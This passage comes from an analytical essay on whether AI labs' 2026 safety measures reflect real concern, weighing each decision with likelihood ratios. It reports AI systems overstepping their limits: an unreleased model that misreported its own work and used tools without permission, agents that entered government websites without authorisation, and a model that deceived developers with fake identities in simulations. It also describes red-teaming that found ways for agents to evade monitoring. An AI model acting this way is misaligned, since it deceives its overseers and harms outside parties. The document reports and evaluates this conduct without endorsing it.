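| Who judges, and when | A colleague who thinks Tarn is sincere, on 1 February |

The new percentages come from Bayes' rule. The sceptic first guessed how likely each result was on each account, allowing for surprises. The chance that Tarn would open sales by October was 80% on the strategic account, 20% on the mixed one and 10% on the sincere one. For a later opening before the repairs were finished, the guesses were 15%, 65% and 20%, and for waiting they were 5%, 15% and 70%. If Tarn waits, the sceptic multiplies those last three figures by the starting confidence in each account, which was 40%, 40% and 20%. That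 gives 2%, 6% and 14%, which add up to 22%. Dividing 14 by 22 gives the new confidence in the sincere account, about 64%.

A defender of Tarn could fill in the same form with a different starting confidence. If the two of them disagree about how likely each result is under each account, they can argue about that, which is a more specific question than whether Tarn is a good company.

Tarn might read the form and wait for the repairs just to pass the test. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats a signal's meaning as emerging from how a community uses it, and that meaning can change once labs know what their critics are looking for. Waiting would cost Tarn $115 million over the five months, so the sceptic can safely publish this prediction unless passing would be worth more than that to Tarn. A prediction that Tarn could fulfil without spending anything, such as whether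 its next safety report mentions hospitals, should be kept sealed until the report comes out.

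## What do the costly restraints of 2026 show?

Nobody filled in a form like the sceptic's before the labs' best-known acts of restraint in 2026. Anyone who now works out what each account would have predicted already knows what happened, so the likelihood ratios here are rough judgements. The ratios compare the sincere and mixed accounts, in which concern about harm played a real part, with the strategic one.

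### Withholding Mythos

Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February. On 7 April, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave one of them, Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It released Fable 5, the version with guardrails, to everyone else on 9 June. Amodei says the wait sacrificed much of a several-month lead.

That claim fails if the model was never dangerous. One sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and thought Anthropic was planting "seeds in the hype garden". Two days after Fable's release, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked this suspicion against the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

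An attacker has to find a software flaw and then work out how to exploit it. On about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had reported that the two models were equally good, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos much weaker than the one the partners received. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. In one simulation, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it.

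The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits, so the partners may have just searched harder. In curl, which is heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the gain in finding flaws was unclear, but that the model family's hacking abilities weren't just hype.

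This rules out the version of the cynical reading in which Anthropic invented the danger. But Anthropic could still have restricted a model that really was dangerous because the restriction was good advertising for a remarkable product.

Publicity can't explain much about the weeks before April, though, because Anthropic hadn't yet announced the model. Ordinary development might. The weaker early version came from an unfinished stage of training, and if that was what Anthropic had in February, it was still building the product for part of the time that Amodei counts as waiting. The clearest restraint is the nine weeks between 7 April and 9 June. At exploiting flaws, Mythos Preview was around four months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5, so nine weeks was about half of that advantage. Both figures are uncertain, and customers also pay for many uses other than hacking.

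A chip shortage may have reduced what Anthropic lost over those nine weeks. Thompson noted in Stratechery that the industry doesn't have enough computing power to meet demand. If Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos to everyone in April, it lost little by not offering it. But a company short only of chips would be unlikely to give away so much usage unless it was courting the recipients. Anthropic may have been doing that, since the partners included Amazon's cloud business and the security company Palo Alto Networks, and free credits are a common way to win large customers.

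Anthropic's response to events after the release makes the advertising story less likely. The US government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's guardrails and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. A lab that wanted people to think its model was dangerous could have cited the order as strong evidence. Anthropic instead argued that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

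Thompson asked why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what Anthropic claimed to want. A worried lab might fight if it thought the guardrails were good enough, and a lab losing sales would fight whether or not they were. The dispute therefore counts against the idea that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger for publicity, but it does little to show that Anthropic would have accepted a longer delay.

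If concern played a real part, there was perhaps an 80% chance that Anthropic would restrict a model this good at hacking. If it cared only about private benefit, the chance was perhaps 40%, given the publicity, the shortage of chips and the customers it could attract. The likelihood ratio is then 2. Anthropic's forecast of how many chips it would have in April could change that considerably. The ratio rises if it had plenty to spare, because the private benefits then look smaller, and falls towards 1 if it had none.

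### Refusing the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any legal purpose, but Anthropic wanted tighter controls on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger the government's systems.

The courts have disagreed about the designation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September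 ruling still stood in mid-November.

To judge Anthropic's motive, we need to know what it expected to lose when it refused. Court filings are an imperfect source for this. A company suing over a government action has to convince the judge that the action is harming it, so it has an incentive to give high estimates of its losses. Those estimates also describe the harm after the government has acted, which may be much worse than the company had expected.

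Anthropic could at least foresee losing the Pentagon's business, because the Pentagon had rejected its conditions. The designation threatened a larger loss, since companies that work for the military might drop Claude to avoid trouble. That loss counts as a sacrifice only if Anthropic knew the designation was a serious possibility when it gave its final answer.

However, whether Anthropic foresaw its losses matters less the longer it holds out. Once the designation was in force, the company could see what it was losing and could have tried to settle by giving up its conditions. In October it was still fighting, although it had lost on appeal and was about to sell shares to the public. But by then backing down would also have hurt the company, because a company that abandons a public stand on principle looks foolish, especially to its own staff.

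The obvious private benefit is admiration. Some people might switch to Claude, or apply for a job at Anthropic, because the company stood up to the Pentagon. A surge of new users after the refusal would show that refusing had benefited Anthropic, but the refusal was strategic only if Anthropic expected a surge big enough to make up for the lost business. As for recruits, Thompson wrote in June that OpenAI had lost huge amounts of talent to Anthropic, but he was describing the years since ChatGPT's release, so most of those people can't have moved because of the refusal.

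Thompson suspects that Anthropic has another motive, wanting the final say over how people use AI. This explains the refusal about as well as a fear of surveillance does, but it fits less well with how little Anthropic asked for. A company that wanted general control would have demanded more than limits on surveillance and weapons. A new law could distinguish between the two motives. If Congress banned the same uses and left enforcement to somebody else, a lab that feared surveillance should be satisfied, but one that wanted control would still insist on its own contract terms.

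Anthropic's secret limit on Fable helps Thompson's case. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges who upheld the designation accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Thompson had pointed out in June that Anthropic's plan to weaken Fable without telling its users confirmed some of its critics' worst fears about this influence. A lab shrewdly managing its reputation would have avoided such a plan during a dispute with the Pentagon. The plan makes Anthropic look high-handed, and makes it harder to believe that the company calculates how everything it does will affect its image.

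Suppose Anthropic had a 60% chance of refusing and continuing to refuse if concern played a real part, since even a worried lab might give in to its own government, and a 15% chance if it acted only for private benefit. The refusal would then be four times as likely if concern played a real part, a ratio of 4. Someone who thinks the admiration was very valuable to Anthropic might raise the 15% to 30%, which would halve the ratio. An internal estimate, made before the refusal, of what Anthropic expected to lose and gain would be better evidence than either guess.

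### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but cancelled the release in late September. According to Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less consistently honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

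In Astra's case, the safety measure was also ordinary quality control. A purely commercial developer would also have worried about an agent that claims to have finished work it hasn't done or makes major changes without asking, because such an agent will drive customers away however capable it is. Businesses that let an AI agent work unsupervised need to know what it did, and a company whose agent damages somebody's systems may face a lawsuit.

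The cancellation still hurt OpenAI. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reported that users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and that the news came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. The loss was probably limited, because OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the next version, is dated 17 November, so OpenAI had a replacement two to seven weeks after 6.1 would have come out.

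There were signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, and OpenAI would have noticed them. This weakens the claim, which Jackson expected people to make, that OpenAI scrapped the launch to excite investors and the public. The political timing gives cynics a better argument, because OpenAI could have used some evidence of good behaviour at the time. A week before the cancellation, it had paused training of its most advanced models after admitting that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The day after the cancellation, OpenAI's president was due at the White House for a meeting between AI executives and President Trump.

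OpenAI cancelled the whole release, which suggests a little more than quality control. A commercial developer might have sold the model as an experimental preview, or put it only into ChatGPT, where users would have liked its better writing and it would have had fewer chances to do damage. We would expect a lab that worried about the faults themselves to cancel the release, but a company that had just been in the news for rogue agents might do the same out of embarrassment.

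The chance of shelving such a model might be 90% if concern played a real part and 75% if it didn't, a ratio of 1.2. The ratio is low because the faults would have hurt OpenAI's customers as well as everyone else. A fault that harmed only outsiders would tell us more about OpenAI's motives. On the same day, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. Among other things, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect the simulation, so the results may exaggerate what it would do in the real world. If they don't, the model could finish a user's task while attacking a stranger, and OpenAI's decision whether to restrict GPT-6 Astra would be a better test of its motives than its decision about 6.1.

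An investigator could learn more from the cancellation by reading the results of any customer trials and the minutes of the release decision. If customers had liked GPT-6.1 and the sales team had wanted to launch it, the safety staff must have overruled a commercial case for release. If customers had complained, the sales team may have welcomed the cancellation.

### Delaying the next training run

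On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Amodei said the company needed time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights, the files someone would have to take to steal the model. He said no safety or security incident had caused the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the passage, in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

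Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees off work to make its models more capable, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. They are about 2% of a staff of over 5,000, but any rival would like to hire them, and they could have spent the time on a better product.

Modelling by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues, and the training run can use whatever the researchers have discovered by the time it begins in January.

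Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one. Lifland expects this to matter more than the six-week training delay, which happens only once. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI is rapidly taking over AI research, this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four.

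Amodei said the delay's main purpose was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of work on those could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day, so the estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't establish that the delay was for show. But the estimate raises a different problem for him. If Anthropic's research will make up nearly all the lost time, the delay may not have reduced its lead much. He could reply that Anthropic will still lose sales because customers will get the next model up to six weeks late, but that assumes the delay carries through to the launch.

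Archimedes, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, raised a simpler doubt, asking whether this was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a group of models and been about to spend the next weeks on their later training anyway, so the supposed pause would be a normal part of the cycle. Another reader, Jacob Young, thought somebody inside would blow the whistle if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. That possibility offers some protection against an outright lie, but less if Anthropic really did postpone the run and would have had trouble starting it in November, because few employees would risk their jobs to report that.

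The reader RogerDearnaley noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount in the autumn. If so, Anthropic lost less than six weeks' ground to its main rival. He also thought Anthropic was less worried than before about Chinese labs catching up, because they now found it harder to train on the outputs of American models.

The timing of the announcement is ambiguous. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic announced the delay eleven days later, so the news can't have raised the price that investors paid in the offering. There is no evidence that Anthropic held back the news because it expected investors to dislike the delay. If it did, that would reflect badly on the company's candour,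 but it would also mean that Anthropic thought the delay was expensive.

Several records could show whether the delay was real:

- **The training plan from before the decision.** If it had the run starting in November, with the data and the design ready by then, Anthropic gave something up. If engineers had already warned that they would need until January, it didn't.
- **The chip logs for November and December.** Chips reserved for pretraining that then stood idle, or went to security and alignment work, would point to a real sacrifice. If Anthropic had always meant to use them for finishing other models in those weeks, Archimedes was right.
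- **The messages in which someone first proposed the delay.** They would show whether security, alignment or an unfinished design came up first.
- **The list of people who moved to safety work, and where they are in the spring.** A transfer that ends as soon as the run begins was cheaper than a permanent one.

Outside evaluators with employee-like access could ask for most of these without publishing any technical secrets. Anthropic could also have given them the training plan before it announced the delay, which would have made the claim much easier to check.

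Until someone sees such records, the delay is modest evidence of real concern. Perhaps 30% of labs with real concern would announce such a delay in Anthropic's position, and 20% of those without it, because a lab gives up little by announcing a delay if the run wasn't ready. The announcement is then 1.5 times as likely from a concerned lab as from an unconcerned one. If the records showed that everything was ready in November, that ratio might be 5 or more, because few unconcerned labs would have waited. If they showed that nothing was ready, the ratio would be close to 1, and the announcement would look misleading.

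### Comparing the four decisions

| Decision | What the lab probably gave up | Main private benefits | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding Mythos | Nine weeks of wider sales, if it had enough chips | Publicity, ties with large customers | 2 |
| Refusing the Pentagon | Military business and some customers who depend on it | Admiration, control over its models | 4 |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Two to seven weeks of sales of a better model | Avoiding an unreliable product, goodwill in Washington | 1.2 |
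| Delaying pretraining | Up to six weeks on the next model | Goodwill, at little cost if the run wasn't ready | 1.5 |

These ratios measure how revealing each situation was, so they don't rank the companies. OpenAI's decision has the lowest ratio because almost any developer would hesitate to sell an agent that misreports its own work. If Anthropic had faced the same choice with the same model, we would have learned just as little from its decision. Shelving Astra also doesn't help us guess whether OpenAI would have refused the Pentagon's terms if it had faced the same consequences.

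If Anthropic's three decisions were independent, their ratios multiply to 12. Someone who began 50% sure that concern plays a real part in the company's decisions would then be about 92% sure, and someone who began at 10% would reach 57%. But the decisions probably weren't independent. If Anthropic was building a reputation for care before it sold shares, that motive could explain much of each decision. In the worst case, the three together would be no stronger evidence than the Pentagon dispute alone, and the same two people would reach 80% and 31%.

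Both calculations leave out the costly measures that Anthropic turned down, and there was at least one in the same period. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work because its forthcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been right, but anyone who counts the November delay in its favour also has to count its decision not to slow down in August against it. OpenAI's pause counts in OpenAI's favour too, although even a selfish lab would have a reason to pause after finding a specific danger in a specific model, as OpenAI had.

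The lists that Calvin and Amodei exchanged suggested a mixed account, in which Anthropic accepts losses it can reverse but resists rules that somebody else enforces. The training delay fits this account, because Anthropic imposed it on itself and can end it at any time. Anthropic's quarrel with the government over Fable, which neither list included, fits too.

Amodei's November essay fits less well. In it, he proposes that the government be able to block both the release and the training of dangerous models. He also opposes any weakening of AI companies' liability for harm and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly supports both positions. If Anthropic works for such a law when Congress takes up a bill, the mixed account will need a different limit. So far, Anthropic has given up very little by making these proposals, since no such bill is close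 to passing and the company can still decide what its lobbyists ask for.

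## What do leaks, reversals and outside inspectors show?

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Reuters covered the story the same day in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Anthropic had published its own proposal for such a law four months earlier, so anyone can compare the private draft with the public proposal.

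### The leaked bill

In its public proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) set out what governments should require of frontier labs. The table compares the proposal with the draft, drawing on Hashim and on Stanciuc's (2026) report, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

| Subject | Public framework, June | Private draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and only on specific matters such as testing | Overrides state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
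| Outside evaluators | Government develops standards for them and explores licensing | They certify themselves, with no standards or licences |
| Blocking a model | Several options, some of which let an agency act when a lab skips its evaluation or a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe | The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal court that the risk is foreseeable and imminent |
| Later changes | An agency reviews which labs the law covers and may write further rules | Commerce can never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

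All four differences favour the labs, and haste doesn't easily explain the one about evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had foreseen this problem, which its framework calls "evaluator shopping", and had suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random. Whoever left that suggestion out of the draft already had Anthropic's description of the problem available.

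Under the draft bill, a model could be blocked only if the risk involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quoted these figures and called the bill "a bad joke". The threshold reveals less than it seems to, because the figures come from California's SB 53. But in that law they mostly affect what a company has to disclose, while the draft used them to decide when anyone may stop a model. The draft also required the risk to be imminent, whereas the framework had required only that it be "foreseeable and material".

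Calvin found another imbalance in the draft's instructions to the court. A judge would have to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the lab, its users and the public, but the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court to restrict a dangerous model.

Some of Anthropic's draft was good. Hashim thought it handled security, AI that escapes its developer's control and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July. The draft would also have required evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours, a deadline that isn't in Anthropic's framework.

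Cimino replied, in a statement Mowshowitz reproduced, that the draft put the framework's ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out much that Anthropic would like to see in law. He said the company would revise the language on state law to make clear that states keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators. He defended some limit on the states, saying that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing a bill without one. He also defended the court's role, saying that a government could abuse the power to halt a model. Mowshowitz answered that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that when a mistake can't be undone, the government should stop the model first and argue later.

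Amodei conceded more in December, in a reply to another critic that 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published in Chinese translation. He said the passage on state law was too broad and that Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill. He also said he had never read the draft. He said he had spent many hours a day for several weeks in 2024 on a California bill, SB 1047, and would have given this draft the same attention if Anthropic had seriously been trying to pass it. But he denied that Anthropic says one thing in public and another in private.

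That isn't true of this draft, though Amodei may have believed it, since he hadn't read the text. If he wasn't involved, the leak reveals less about his motives than about what his policy staff wrote when they expected few people to see it. In the same reply, he takes credit for Anthropic's key role in passing an Illinois law he considers the strongest in the country. Hashim lists it among the laws the draft would have overridden.

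Hashim attributes the draft to fear, arguing that Anthropic was protecting itself from a federal government that had already targeted it. That would explain the slow route through a court, and it isn't a greedy motive, because a lab can fear both its own models and an official who might switch them off out of spite. But it doesn't explain the treatment of the states. A lab that wanted somebody to be able to stop a dangerous model, and didn't trust the White House to do it fairly, had a good reason to leave that power with California and Illinois. Cimino's point about winning votes in Congress explains this better, although Anthropic was conceding a lot before the bargaining had begun.

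Amodei defended the court by arguing that an agency that can block models as it likes may become lax, because nobody forces it to follow a disciplined procedure, while one that has to justify itself to a judge will be more rigorous. This is a decent argument for involving a court, but it doesn't justify telling the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from allowing it.

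Suppose a lab that cared only about private benefit had a 60% chance of sending Congress a draft this much weaker than its public position, and a lab with real concern, hurried and afraid of the administration, had a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio for real concern is then one half, enough to cancel the evidence from withholding Mythos. The promise to revise the draft doesn't change that, because almost any company would make one after such a row. Amodei's latest promise, that Anthropic will support the measures in his November essay, will be easier to test against what its lobbyists do when a strong bill nears a vote.

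### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Lawsuits can bring out far more documents than a leak, but each side's lawyers choose which ones to publicise. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. OpenAI responded by publishing some of the founders' emails.

In one of these emails, from January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, because publishing everything might help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. He added that sharing was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. Sutskever gave a safety reason for future secrecy and a private benefit as the reason for present openness, as we would expect at a lab with mixed motives.

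Musk's lawyers also obtained a journal that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept in 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company and who should control it. In the journal, Brockman asked himself what would get him to $1 billion, and wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk. OpenAI accused Musk of quoting the journal out of context and published longer extracts.

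Brockman had no audience to impress, so the journal is probably candid. But a wish to be rich is compatible with the sincere, strategic and mixed accounts of any safety measure OpenAI has taken. The entry would be much stronger evidence if it described a particular safety promise as a good way to raise money. The lawsuit was also about ownership and control, so the lawyers looked for documents on those subjects. If the exhibits contain more about money than about testing models, that doesn't mean the founders thought more about money.

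Even a private message may be written to persuade the person who receives it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI didn't exist yet, and Altman had no reason to expect the public to read the email. But Musk had already warned publicly that AI was dangerous, and he went on to fund OpenAI.

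### Promises that became expensive

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle dangerous models. The first version, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if other companies didn't, and put more weight on published safety goals and regular risk reports. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

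Critics can reply that Anthropic made the promise when it was easy to keep and withdrew it when it was about to become hard. The timing fits that reading, since in 2023 the company had no model that came close to requiring a pause, and in February 2026 it had Mythos. But the timing would be much the same if Anthropic had sincerely changed its mind, because a company learns how hard it is to prove a model safe only once it has a dangerous one.

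Kaplan's reason is a real safety argument, because a pause by one lab may let a less careful one take the lead. But it was also a good argument in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors. By 2026, Anthropic had learned that no government was going to make those competitors stop. If that is why it changed its mind, it should have become more supportive of laws that would stop every lab at once. The June framework and Amodei's later essays fit this prediction, but the leaked draft doesn't.

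But a lab that was simply no longer willing to restrain itself would be unlikely to hold back Mythos two months later or delay its next training run in November. Those delays lasted weeks, whereas the old promise could have stopped the company for years. The best explanation is probably that Anthropic honestly changed its mind and that there is also a limit to what it will give up, which rules out open-ended commitments.

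Anthropic had already separated this policy from its legal obligations. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires labs to publish a safety framework. Anthropic wrote a new compliance framework, the weaker second framework on Calvin's list, and kept the scaling policy as a voluntary statement of what it considered best practice. Lawyers would recommend this arrangement to a sincere lab too, because an ambitious promise becomes a liability once a state can enforce it. But the arrangement left Anthropic freer to weaken the scaling policy a few weeks later.

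OpenAI gave itself a similar way out in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, now says the company may adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. It deserves some credit for writing the exception down before it needed it. The two companies' leaders distrust each other and have different reputations, yet both decided not to be bound by promises that their rivals don't keep. This gives some support to the argument that competition matters more than founders' beliefs, but it falls well short of showing that the beliefs make no difference, because neither company gave up voluntary restraint altogether.

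### Evaluators inside the labs

The accuracy of Anthropic's risk reports mattered more once the company had put more weight on them. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said it understated how much the company's progress had accelerated. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

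This error counts against the theory that Anthropic hypes its technology, since a company trying to impress investors before a share sale would more likely have exaggerated its progress. Understating its progress would suit a company that wanted to avoid pressure to slow down, and in August Anthropic was insisting that it didn't need to slow down. The error could also be an honest mistake about something new and hard to measure.

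Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for progress accelerated by AI. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It therefore accepted the consequence of meeting the threshold without agreeing with METR about current models. An investigator would have to read the drafts of the report and the comments on them to learn whether anyone had deliberately played down the August figures.

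METR is in a better position than most outsiders to do that. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

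The redactions may matter a great deal, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers go faster. It had given much the same reason for secretly weakening Fable, and in both cases readers can't judge whether the danger or the commercial lead mattered more to Anthropic. METR's staff have seen the missing evidence, though, and were able to tell the public how important it was.

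The main objection to these schemes is that evaluators depend on the labs for access. Karpf expected evaluators who work by invitation to go easy on the labs, but METR has so far published findings that embarrassed both companies. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and they found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models. It signed an agreement with METR a few weeks after the report came out. This is some evidence that OpenAI doesn't punish critical evaluators, though dropping METR at that moment would have looked terrible.

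An evaluator may avoid the most awkward question to keep its access to a lab, and nobody outside would know. Anthropic's June framework suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and having an agency assign them to labs at random. The labs could set up something similar without waiting for Congress, by paying into a fund and letting an independent body choose their inspectors. That would be better evidence of sincerity than the present agreements, because a lab with something to hide would have more to fear from an inspector it couldn't choose.

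### Who leaves and who stays

Former employees have already seen inside a lab, so they don't need its permission to look. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere about the danger, since he gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies. It is weaker evidence about why Anthropic takes its safety measures. He accused the company of gambling with people's lives, but people can take such risks while sincerely hoping for a good outcome.

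Hubinger's answer makes Coxon's testimony more useful. Newton reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and wasn't clearly on track to find one, but that he believed it was trying its best. The two agreed about the danger even though Hubinger had an incentive to defend his employer and Coxon had one to justify leaving. Hubinger had also given similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk, before Claude existed. Together, their statements are strong evidence that at least some of the people who build Anthropic's models really are afraid of them.

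Former and current employees disagree about whether the company is acting responsibly, but that disagreement is harder to learn from. People who stop trusting a lab's leaders tend to leave, and people who still trust them tend to stay, so the two groups will give opposite accounts even if everyone is honest. An investigator would do better to ask both groups about the same decision, such as dropping the promise to stop, and see whether they remember the same arguments. Zarkesh's letter is useful partly because it describes how a specific policy changed.

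Counting resignations can be misleading too. Newton mentions another safety researcher who left Anthropic in February to study poetry, distressed by the pace of progress and the company's part in it. Suppose that 1,000 of Tarn's 5,000 employees are seriously worried about AI, compared with 50 of a rival's 5,000. If one in a hundred worried employees resigns in protest each year, Tarn will have ten such resignations a year and the rival one every two years. Tarn will look far more reckless, although the two companies differ only in how many worried people they hired.

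## When does a lab's motive matter?

Finding out why a lab took a safety measure can require emails and forecasts that few outsiders will ever see, but many decisions about labs don't depend on the answer. A tenant can test the sprinklers without knowing whether the landlord installed them to protect people or to get an insurance discount. The landlord's reason matters if the tenant has to rely on a promise to maintain them after the discount ends.

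A lab's motive helps predict what it will do once restraint no longer benefits it. That prediction is most valuable to people who can't see what the lab does or compel it to do anything.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A proposed law is easier to judge because anyone can read it. The economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, and was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he recalled that some even feared he would get rid of the rules. He concluded that companies often want regulators to protect them from competition. He named his theory after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because they sell more alcohol when legal sellers are closed.

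A Sunday closing law has the same effect on drinking whoever campaigned for it. But the campaigners' motives can affect what the law contains. Yandle pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that bootleggers would not support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because they want less competition, not less alcohol.

Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which made every new coal-fired power plant install scrubbers, expensive equipment that cleans the smoke, even if the plant burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, as did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because power companies now had less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west. A limit on pollution would have let each plant choose the cheapest way to meet it. Yandle advises looking for rules that require a particular technology or are stricter for newcomers than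 for established firms. In AI, a law might require the kind of filter that one lab already sells, instead of simply requiring that models not help people break into hospitals.

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI. He described the Baptists as people who truly believe AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers as chief executives who would profit from rules that keep out startups and open-source developers. He warned that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His evidence was that the largest American banks grew much larger after Congress tightened banking law in 2010. But they might have grown without the law, so their growth is weak evidence that they captured it.

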